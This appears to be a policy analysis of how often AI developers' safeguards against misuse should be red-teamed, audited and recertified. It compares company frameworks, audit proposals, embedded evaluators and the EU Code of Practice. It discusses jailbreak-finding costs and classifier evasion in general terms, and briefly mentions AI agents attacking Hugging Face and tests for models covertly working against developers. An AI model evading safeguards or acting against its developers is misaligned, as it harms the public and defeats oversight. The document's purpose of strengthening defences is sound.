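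A Risk Report has to explain how the models' capabilities, the ways they might cause harm and the active safeguards relate to each other. It also assesses the overall risk and gives Anthropic's reasons for believing that the benefits justify it. Anthropic publishes the reports with some redactions and aims to have credible, independent outsiders review them. In April 2026, it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the company's board, to request these reviews and approve the reviewers.

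Looking at all the safeguards together should help Anthropic notice gaps between platforms, as long as the report covers every platform, which the February 2026 report did not. Safeguards could also change several times between reports written six months apart, as Fable 5's did in the summer of 2026.

For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include bug bounties, red-teaming and threat intelligence to continually assess the threat of jailbreaks, as well as classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". That minimum is hard to apply because Anthropic's early classifiers performed so differently against human attackers. The prototype in the bug bounty withstood attack, the version in the public demonstration was broken within a week,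 and the version released with Claude Opus 4 had not been tested on that scale. Anyone checking the promise would first need to know which of these is the "initial" system, and then have red-teamers attack the old and new classifiers under the same conditions.

Another of Anthropic's goals, which would be easier to check, is for its internal red team to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bounty programmes combined. Anthropic could test this by giving both groups the same unchanged system for a month and comparing what they find. The policy lists this goal among its plans for a future in which AI can automate much of AI research. The details belong to a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which Anthropic will grade itself. GovAI points out that Anthropic describes these goals as "no hard commitments", though the company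 accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

### xAI's number and Anthropic's judgement

xAI has chosen a number. In its Risk Management Framework, the company set a limit for releasing a system: the system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a company that builds coding models, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others.

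Anthropic argues that nobody can yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. It therefore asks developers to make a strong argument that their safeguards are hard to bypass reliably and for long. Version 2 of its policy also required red-teaming but did not set in advance how many hours testers should work, what access they should have or what score would pass.

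A numerical commitment is easier to enforce than a commitment to provide a "strong" argument, because it can be checked more quickly. If xAI published its test queries and grading rules, anyone could run the queries, grade the answers and see whether the company had met its commitment. Even if the queries were kept secret, an auditor could do this in a day.

But the result depends on who writes the queries and how many there are. A model that answered four of 100 restricted queries would pass, although the 95 per cent upper bound on its true answer rate would be about 9 per cent. With 30 answers to 1,000 queries, the bound would be about 4 per cent. The company could also train the model on similar queries until it passed, without making it more resistant to a new jailbreak. A persistent user could still get answers from a model that met the limit. If every attempt had an independent 1 in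 20 chance of success, someone who reworded a question 14 times would probably get an answer.

A limit on the answer rate also leaves out the effort of finding a jailbreak, which deep red-teaming measures. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker with its toolkit could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for about $58. The attacks covered several domains, so the result does not show that Grok 4.5 exceeded xAI's biology and chemistry limit, but it does show why a developer needs a second measure. A system could refuse 96 per cent of restricted queries and still be cheap to defeat for someone who knew which techniques to combine.

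Judgement can take account of what testers learn. Suppose Anthropic had adopted a rule in early 2025 that a classifier passes if it survives 3,000 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. The bounty prototype would have passed, although it refused far too much traffic to be sold. A minimum number of queries would have had a similar problem with the later two-stage system, which held up in its bounty but not against experts who tested it outside the bounty. Requiring a fixed number of hours also rewards a company for hiring slow or badly equipped testers. The Anthropic employee who led the development of version 3 adds, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that some of the old requirements seemed to be distorting the company's safety work.

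The company making this judgement has a conflict of interest, because it also wants to sell the model. If testers find a universal jailbreak after 40 hours, Anthropic can argue that 40 hours is a long time, that the jailbreak was narrow, or that it would soon have been patched. Each argument may be correct, but without a standard set beforehand, a reader can't tell whether the company would also have accepted 20 hours.

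A developer could avoid much of this by setting the details separately for each release, just before the tests begin. It would publish the hours of testing, the testers' access and the result that would stop the launch, much as medical researchers register a trial before they collect data. The developer could change the rules for the next release if attackers had improved, but it could not choose a pass mark after seeing the score.

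Neither approach determines when to test again. Google DeepMind relies on events to decide this. It builds its framework around critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, it makes a safety case for the model's safeguards. Under version 3.0 of the framework, it may update the safety case and the safeguards if monitoring after release shows that this is necessary. This avoids pointless tests of systems that are working well. But monitoring is most likely to reveal attacks that the safeguards detect, so the rule may not prompt a new test when an attacker has evaded both the safeguards and the monitor.

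### Competitors' safeguards as part of the standard

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow their standards to depend partly on what other companies do. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

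Anthropic made a related change in version 3 of its policy. Earlier versions committed it to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic reasons that if one careful company stopped while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

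This reasoning follows the uplift model, in which a poorly protected rival reduces the harm that any one assistant adds. It means that testers can no longer decide whether a safeguard passes from a red-team result alone. A set of safeguards that takes experts 50 hours to break might fail this year and pass next year because a competitor has released a more weakly protected model. Someone would also have to test the competitor's safeguards with the same access and the same list of requests, which few companies can do.

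### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the frameworks of all twelve companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They drew up 65 weighted criteria and scored each framework on all of them. For each score they give quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so companies and outsiders can dispute individual judgements.

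Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including safeguards | 21% | 54% |
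| Governance | 20% | 75% |

A framework that adopted every best practice found across the twelve companies would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median. A typical company could therefore greatly improve its framework by copying commitments its competitors have already made. The remaining 46 points would require commitments that none of the companies had made in full.

The criteria for treating risks include whether a company keeps monitoring its safeguards and compares the results with thresholds set in advance. Stelling and colleagues want each framework to pair indicators of risk with indicators of how well the safeguards work. When a risk indicator reaches a certain level, the safeguard indicator must reach a corresponding one, and the company should pause if it cannot achieve this. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 is a safeguard indicator. To justify it, xAI would have to show that a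 model that answers 4 per cent of restricted queries keeps the expected harm below some stated amount. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating such an amount.

They also want companies to verify throughout a model's life that its safeguards still work, because new attack methods can require better safeguards even when the model's capabilities stay the same. By that standard, OpenAI's exemption for models whose capabilities have not materially changed is too broad.

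Vague wording was a common reason for low marks. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Frameworks that include numbers can still be vague. For example, METR quotes xAI's framework as outlining thresholds, metrics and procedures that the company "may utilize". Independent checks on the companies' decisions were rare, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

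The study measures only what the companies' documents contain, and a company can promise little but test thoroughly, or do the reverse. The scores also reflect whether a commitment is present more than how good it is. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, and their criteria follow an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. A company that disagrees with that proposal has some reason to dispute its score.

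Stelling and colleagues scored developers' 2025 frameworks and found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They recommend change logs so that outsiders can tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. Anthropic, which received the highest score, has since replaced the policy they assessed. Its change log lists five versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

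## A proposal to audit each safeguard as often as it changes

The developers' frameworks are mostly vague about when a safeguard has to be retested. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest a general rule of assessing each part of a company's safety work at a pace that matches how quickly that part changes. They want independent auditors to do this, with deep access to non-public information, and to downgrade their approval when the facts behind it change. Some of the more than 40 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, organizations that test AI systems, so they know the work well and would also gain from more of it.

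### Three schedules

Brundage and colleagues observe that an audit finding can be accurate on the day of the assessment but misleading within days or weeks, so they sort what auditors examine by how quickly it changes.

Governance, safety culture, incident response and general security change slowly, so auditors examine them in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident can also prompt a review of whether the company applied its controls and made sensible decisions about the risk. The system's behaviour, its settings and the ways people use it change fastest, so software monitors them continuously, logs every change and raises an alert when the system departs from what the auditors approved. A lead auditor combines the evidence, since different specialists collect it at different times.

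Catching the 11-month gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers would have required two of these schedules: continuous monitoring of settings and a less frequent review to check that the monitoring covered every platform.

### A certificate and a classifier update

An ordinary audit report stays on a company's website after the system it describes is no longer in use. Brundage and colleagues propose replacing it with a certificate that is valid only while its assumptions hold. The auditor writes down the conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and defines what counts as a material change. When such a change occurs, the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate until someone reviews it. A simpler version of the certificate expires on a fixed date.

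In a hypothetical case, an auditor certifies on 1 March that a developer's safeguards make it hard for a novice to get help with biological weapons. The certificate has four conditions.

- The assistant runs model version 4 with classifier version 7.
- At least 99.9 per cent of traffic on every platform passes through the classifier.
- The classifier catches at least 95 per cent of planted harmful requests.
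- No published universal jailbreak keeps working for more than seven days.

The auditor also records that red-teamers spent 400 hours on this configuration without finding a universal jailbreak. The certificate expires on 1 September in any case.

On 10 June the developer's engineers retrain the classifier to reduce false refusals and release version 8. The first condition no longer holds, and within minutes the monitoring software marks the certificate as under review. By evening, a program has confirmed that traffic on every platform still passes through the classifier. Version 8 catches 965 of 1,000 planted requests, compared with 970 for version 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

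The auditor can therefore renew most of the certificate the same day. The red-teaming result is harder to renew because testers spent those 400 hours on version 7. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 400 hours gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about one per 133 hours. If testers now spend 60 hours on version 8 and again find none, the bound for version 8 alone is one per 20 hours. The auditor can issue a new certificate with this weaker evidence, or wait two weeks while five full-time testers repeat the whole search.

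Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer updates its classifiers every day, so its certificate would always be under review. The auditor could avoid this by approving a type of update in advance. For example, it could accept any update that only adds newly reported jailbreaks to the training data, leaves the blocking threshold unchanged and lowers recall by no more than one percentage point. Each update would have to be compared with the version that the auditor certified. If each were compared only with the previous day's version, ten updates that each lowered recall by half a percentage point would all pass, even though recall would have fallen by five points in total.

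Attackers can also learn something new even if the developer changes nothing. In the example, only the last condition and the expiry date address this, and a jailbreak that its finder keeps private triggers neither.

### What should count as a material change

Brundage and colleagues admit there is no consensus on what should trigger recertification. Financial auditors have thresholds for when an error is large enough to matter, but nobody has agreed on similar ones for AI, such as how much a model's capabilities must change before it needs recertifying. Developers update AI systems far more often than companies in other regulated industries update their products, and the effects may be subtle or gradual. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about planned changes in advance, and they warn auditors against overreacting.

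The invented certificate shows how hard it is to set thresholds. Its 95 per cent for planted requests and one point for lost recall could just as easily have been 90 per cent and two points. Capabilities are a little easier, because a gain usually shows up in benchmark scores. If a safeguard becomes less resistant to jailbreaks that nobody has thought of yet, the loss may not show up in any score until someone finds one.

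Conditional certificates have precedents. Brundage and colleagues point out that in information security, certified organisations must keep their controls working and correct weaknesses as circumstances change. In aviation, an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval.

### Assurance levels and their cost

Outsiders can rely more on a certificate when the auditor has looked more thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors trust much of what the company tells them, while at the highest they should be able to rule out significant deception.

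| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety classifiers on or off | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals, safety documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
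| 4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of hardware and premises at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain, and the dates for the last two levels depend on large investments beginning soon. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

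Auditors at the first level do only limited red-teaming, and their conclusions have what Brundage and colleagues call a "short half-life". At the second level, they do extensive red-teaming and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. The paper lists certificates that degrade automatically only at the third level, which nobody could yet carry out when it was written in January 2026. Until third-level audits are possible, auditors have to rely on partial monitoring, expiry dates and the company's willingness to report its changes.

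Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major model releases occur roughly every 110 days. A company that released models at that rate and commissioned a first-level audit of each one would spend between $1 million and $2 million a year. But a second-level audit takes months, so the company could release its next model before the auditors had finished with the last one.

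### Where speed of change gives the wrong schedule

Resistance to jailbreaks can change with every classifier update and every new trick attackers discover. Under the rule, software should therefore monitor it continuously, as it does other fast-changing behaviour. But software measures it poorly, and experts need days or weeks to measure it well. If experts spend six weeks searching for jailbreaks and the developer replaces the classifier every two, their final report describes a system three versions out of date. Ordering searches more often would not solve this, because the system would still change before each search ended.

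Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models (including their classifiers and refusal training), surrounding systems (such as logging and access control) and governance. Model audits cost the most, delay releases the most and produce findings that become outdated fastest. Governance audits cost the least, and their findings last longest. A company that scheduled audits by speed of change alone would therefore have to repeat its most expensive audit most often.

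Brundage and colleagues write that the schedule should probably depend on the effect on risk, on uncertainties and assumptions, and on the assurance level, as well as on the speed of change. These additions help somewhat. A universal jailbreak could do great harm and nobody can predict when one will turn up, so impact and uncertainty are both reasons not to leave the testing to a program. A higher assurance level also provides for more red-teaming. But the list leaves out the cost and duration of the test itself. Brundage and colleagues consider cost when they discuss which level to choose, not how often to test.

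A standard model for scheduling inspections includes it. Suppose that a safeguard fails at random, *λ* times a year on average, that each failure does harm at a rate of *h* dollars a year until someone finds it, and that each test costs *C* dollars and always finds the failure. If someone tests every *T* years, a failure lasts half an interval on average, so the yearly cost of testing and undetected failures together is

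*C*/*T* + *λhT*/2.

The cost is lowest when

*T* = √(2*C*/(*λh*)).

If a failure occurs once a year and does $40,000 of harm a day, a program that can detect it for $10 should run about every ten hours. If only a $500,000 red-team exercise can detect it, the best interval is about three months. The safeguard changes equally fast in both cases, so the intervals differ only because of the price of the test. If failures became four times as frequent, both intervals would halve, to about five hours and seven weeks.

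The model is too simple to set a real schedule, since red-teamers miss things and nobody knows *h* for a rare catastrophe. But it does show that speed of change is one of three quantities that matter. It also suggests a use for tests of intermediate cost. An automated attack like those FAR.AI runs could follow each classifier update, and if the cost of finding a jailbreak fell markedly, the experts could return early.

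### Schedules for payment cards and banks

Companies already follow schedules that combine cheap, frequent tests with expensive, rare ones. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) requires businesses that handle card data to scan their systems for known vulnerabilities at least every three months and to have a penetration test, in which people try to break in, at least once a year. They must repeat both after a significant change. If the penetration testers find an exploitable weakness, the business must fix it and have the test repeated to confirm the fix.

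The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. Most of them must test the computer systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Firms that the authorities select must also undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which skilled attackers imitate the methods of real criminals or hostile states against the firm's live systems. They must do this at least every three years, though the authorities can make the tests more or less frequent depending on the firm's risk.

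Both schemes test the same computers in two ways, at different intervals. The computers' rate of change cannot explain the different intervals, because it is the same for both tests. A more likely reason is that a scan costs little and disrupts nobody, while a penetration test requires experts and planning. Rules for AI safeguards could follow the same structure, with planted requests every day, automated attacks after every update, and an expert search for weaknesses with each major release.

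Banks' testing intervals would not suit frontier AI. A bank may use the same core software for many years, so findings from a two-year-old test can still be relevant. But OpenAI replaces its leading model within months, so a three-year cycle could miss whole generations of models.

A vulnerability scan also depends on public catalogues of known flaws, and software patches exist to remove most of those flaws. Jailbreaks have no such catalogue, and blocking one may leave similar ones open, as AISI expected with GPT-5.6. A repeated test that confirms a fix is therefore less useful for a language model than for a payment server.

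The term "significant change" is also easier to apply to a network than to a classifier. Engineers know when they have added a server or moved card data to a new supplier, and they usually know which connections this affects. Retraining a classifier may change all its weights slightly, and no one can tell from the weights which attacks now work. A developer would therefore have to run a new penetration test after every retraining or risk missing an update that let new attacks through.

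Card companies and financial supervisors can penalise a business that skips a test, but the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would be voluntary unless a law, an insurer or a large customer required them.

### Internal audits and the burden on staff

Internal auditors could do some of the work without taking secrets outside the company. They check the company's controls and report to its board, which gives them some independence from the teams they examine. In a paper written at Arcadia Impact's AI governance taskforce, Gomez and colleagues consider how often such auditors should review a frontier developer.

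In most industries, internal auditors look at high-risk areas about once a year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three. Gomez and colleagues think a yearly audit suits governance and stable infrastructure, but findings about models may be out of date months before the next one. The audit plan can also go out of date. Professional standards require auditors to reassess the risks behind it at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a quarterly review. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyber attacks in which humans still closely directed its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. Auditors following a plan based on the August report could have been examining the wrong risks three months later.

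Auditing more often takes more time from the people under review, who have to give interviews, find documents, demonstrate procedures and report on repairs. Gomez and colleagues say that documented cases of auditing more than once a year are rare, even in high-risk industries. They would reserve such frequent audits for the riskiest areas or the aftermath of a serious incident.

Suppose that each audit takes a quarter of a company's safeguard engineers' time for four weeks. One audit a year would use about 2 per cent of the team's working time, quarterly audits about 9 per cent, and monthly audits about a quarter. The same engineers repair jailbreaks, so very frequent audits could lengthen the time to patch, which an auditor would want to shorten.

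After an unexpected event, auditors can do a shorter, unscheduled review in six to eight weeks, but that is still 40 to 50 per cent of the average gap between major releases. Gomez and colleagues therefore also recommend continuous auditing, in which programs collect and check evidence automatically. This interrupts staff less, but the company has to build and maintain the tools, protect the sensitive data they collect, and have someone check that they work. That check matters because an automated audit that relied on the classifiers' log would have had no data from Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the log was off too.

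### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The first step of his plan was for each frontier company to have embedded evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that these evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to, including those for safeguards.

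Anthropic committed to adopting evaluators with employee-level access without waiting for others. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and access comparable to that of internal risk teams. They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and the company could remove sensitive information but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that OpenAI would also adopt such evaluators.

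Embedded evaluators could make up for the lack of agreed thresholds. They can learn about a classifier update in advance, ask the engineers what is changing, and judge whether an earlier finding still applies. A small team could not repeat thousands of hours of red-teaming after each update, but it could tell when the red-teaming needs to be repeated.

Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep assurance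 separate from consulting and to avoid depending on any one client for much of their revenue. At their third level and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

METR's arrangement is closer to what Amodei described. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with colleagues, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it considers those redactions justified.

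METR was then the only organisation at the top of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Those in the middle tier have less access but can publish without permission. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio's speciality is relevant to misuse safeguards, so publishing an unfavourable finding about biological risks could still require Anthropic's consent.

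In a report of 5 November, METR concluded from internal data and interviews that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This work began before the embedded scheme and is separate from it. If new models also arrive faster, audit findings will go out of date sooner. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check.

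### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it promises them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. It calls this a first phase.

The terms vary, and the blogger thezvi quotes them in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests, with a second assessment of about eight weeks planned for early 2027.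 Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which employees they can speak to. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Thezvi considers the projects worthwhile but far short of employee-level access. He notes that the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and that none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed likewise see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

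The four projects seem to fall between the first and second of Brundage and colleagues' levels. They last weeks to months, and the assessors see much non-public material, but only within an agreed scope. METR's work at Anthropic is closer to the third level because it is broader and METR can publish without approval. However, that level would require full access to the models, including the architecture, which Anthropic withholds.

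OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. That focus is understandable after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but none of the four organisations has been asked to search for jailbreaks in the products customers use. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitors but have not yet decided what it will cover.

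## Testing schedules in European and American law

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit outside assessors and negotiated the terms themselves. The European Union and three American states have also passed laws on how developers of frontier models must manage severe risks. The European rules come with a fairly detailed testing schedule, while the American laws mostly require companies to publish their plans and follow them.

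### The legal standing of the EU's Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models advanced enough to cause harm on a large scale. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks. The Act gives few details of how to do this, but the Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice provides them. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

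Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories can show they comply with the Act by adhering to the Code, while other companies have to show this another way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list of signatories. Signing doesn't give a company full legal protection. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, specifies that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

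The duties began in August 2025. Enforcement starts one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). The Commission's AI Office has therefore been able to act on new models since August 2026. Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

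### Lighter evaluations and full assessments

The Code, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has two levels of assessment. At the lighter level, signatories run evaluations, which can be automated, throughout a model's life at trigger points they choose and justify in their safety frameworks. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training compute, or a change in who can use the model. The Code's examples do not include a new version of a safeguard, though a company could add that.

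In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, and if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this before releasing a model and repeat it whenever certain conditions arise. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, such as a test of identity checks that haven't changed.

The more a developer relies on a safeguard in deciding to accept a risk, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. Classifiers need extensive testing, including attempts to jailbreak them, if they are all that stops a model from helping with a weapon, but little if the model lacks the knowledge to help. The developer must use at least state-of-the-art techniques, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, so replaying stored attacks would hardly be enough.

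The Code sets no minimum number of red-teaming hours and no passing score, but it suggests giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days for most risks. Five full-time testers would work about 800 hours in that time. If they spent all of it attacking and found no universal jailbreak, the 95 per cent upper bound on the discovery rate would be about one per 270 hours. In practice, the 20 days also have to cover designing the tests and analysing the results.

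Qualified outside evaluators must take part in the full assessment unless the developer searches early and cannot find any. They must not depend on the developer financially. A consultancy that runs a joint business with the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic, could find this hard to meet.

After release, the developer monitors the model, for example by running bug bounties and watching public forums. It also gives an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow its disclosure procedure, the developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It also needs their permission to train its models on their test inputs and the answers, even to teach the model to refuse a jailbreak they found.

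### When a change is material

Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

Under the Code, the developer must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification "has been materially undermined". One such ground is that a listed condition has occurred, and another is that the model's capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies) or affordances (such as access to tools) "have changed or will change materially". Other grounds include changes in how people use the model, serious incidents, near misses, and developments that cast doubt on earlier evaluations. Any of these grounds also requires a full assessment.

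| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| First Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report |
| Update because the developer changed the model | Before the changed model reaches the market |
| Update for another reason | Within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| Routine update for the most capable models | At least every six months |
| Sending a completed update to the AI Office | Five business days, with the same possible extension |
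| Review of the company's safety framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds for doubt |

"Materially" has no numerical definition. The Code's examples of when to update a Model Report don't include a weakened safeguard, although its examples of when to review the whole framework include safeguards that have become "materially less effective". The general rule would still require an update if the developer knew of a serious loss of robustness. But a developer that retrains a classifier and doesn't attack the new version may have no grounds to believe it is weaker. The Code's general duty to keep assessing risk makes this excuse less convincing, but the Code doesn't specify how thoroughly the developer must check.

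OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework largely repeats the Code's exceptions to the six-month rule, but loosens one of them. The Code exempts a model whose capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, whereas OpenAI exempts one whose capabilities have not *materially* changed.

### Similarly safe or safer models

The Code relaxes several duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have passed a full assessment, with the report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published. Companies will probably use older reference models mainly for small, cheap models, because a new frontier model would score well above them.

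To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight capability tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm, or know of any difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. If the model meets these conditions, the developer doesn't need outside evaluators before or after release, and doesn't have to make six-monthly updates or publish a summary of the Model Report.

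A program can check the capability scores in a day, but checking the safeguards takes much longer. The Code rules out only "known differences" between the two models. Franco's attacks succeeded about three times as often on Claude Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, but a developer that hadn't run this kind of comparison would not have known about the difference. The Code also requires a safety margin for uncertainty about the new model. A cautious company could meet this requirement by having red-teamers attack the model for a few days.

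If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, and may have replaced both models by then.

### One model under the Code

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code releases a model on 1 March, after a full assessment with outside evaluators. In its Model Report, the developer accepts the risk because experts needed 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak and because it fixes jailbreaks quickly. The report lists two conditions that would undermine this reasoning: the classifier catches less than 95 per cent of planted harmful requests, or a published universal jailbreak works for more than seven days.

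On 1 April, engineers retrain the classifier to reduce false refusals. The Code treats copies of a model with different safeguards as different versions, so it covers this change. Recall on planted requests falls from 97 to 96.5 per cent. Neither condition for updating the report has been met, so the company can reasonably leave it unchanged. It has to run a lighter evaluation only if it chose classifier updates as a trigger point. If recall had fallen to 94 per cent, it would have had to complete a full assessment and update the report before using the new classifier. It is harder to say whether 40 hours of red-teaming against the old classifier still supports the justification. A strict reader could say that the company has replaced the safeguard its case depended on and needs a new search.

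On 1 June, the company releases a new checkpoint that has been trained further and is better at programming. Under the Code, further training is one way that capabilities can change materially. If this gain is material, the company must finish a full assessment and update the report before the release, so evaluators who need 20 business days have to start by early May. If the gain is small, the company may be able to treat the checkpoint as similarly safe to the March version. The company makes this judgement first, though the AI Office can challenge it.

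On 1 August, someone publishes a universal jailbreak. The company should notice quickly if it monitors public forums. If it fixes the weakness in two days, it can argue that its justification still holds, because it expected jailbreaks and promised to fix them. The AI Office might answer that this was a near miss, because someone could have used the jailbreak to cause serious harm. If the jailbreak works for ten days, one of the listed conditions has occurred, and the company must do a full assessment and update its report.

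There is no fixed number of days for this update because the company did not cause the change. Under the most natural reading, the company can also release a repair immediately, because the jailbreak, not the repair, triggered the update. If the risk is unacceptable in the meantime, the company has to restrict access or withdraw the model as necessary. If someone uses the jailbreak for a serious cyberattack, the company has to send the AI Office an initial incident report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

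A routine update is due on 1 September unless the company has already submitted one. The model has changed since March, so the company can skip the update only if the new checkpoint counts as similarly safe or a more capable model will arrive within a month. Between March and September, the company does three more full assessments on the strictest reading and none on the most lenient.

### California, New York and Illinois

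California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 begins to take effect on the same day, but large developers don't need a framework or an audit until 2028.

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws, and the table adds requirements from their texts on testing and changed models.

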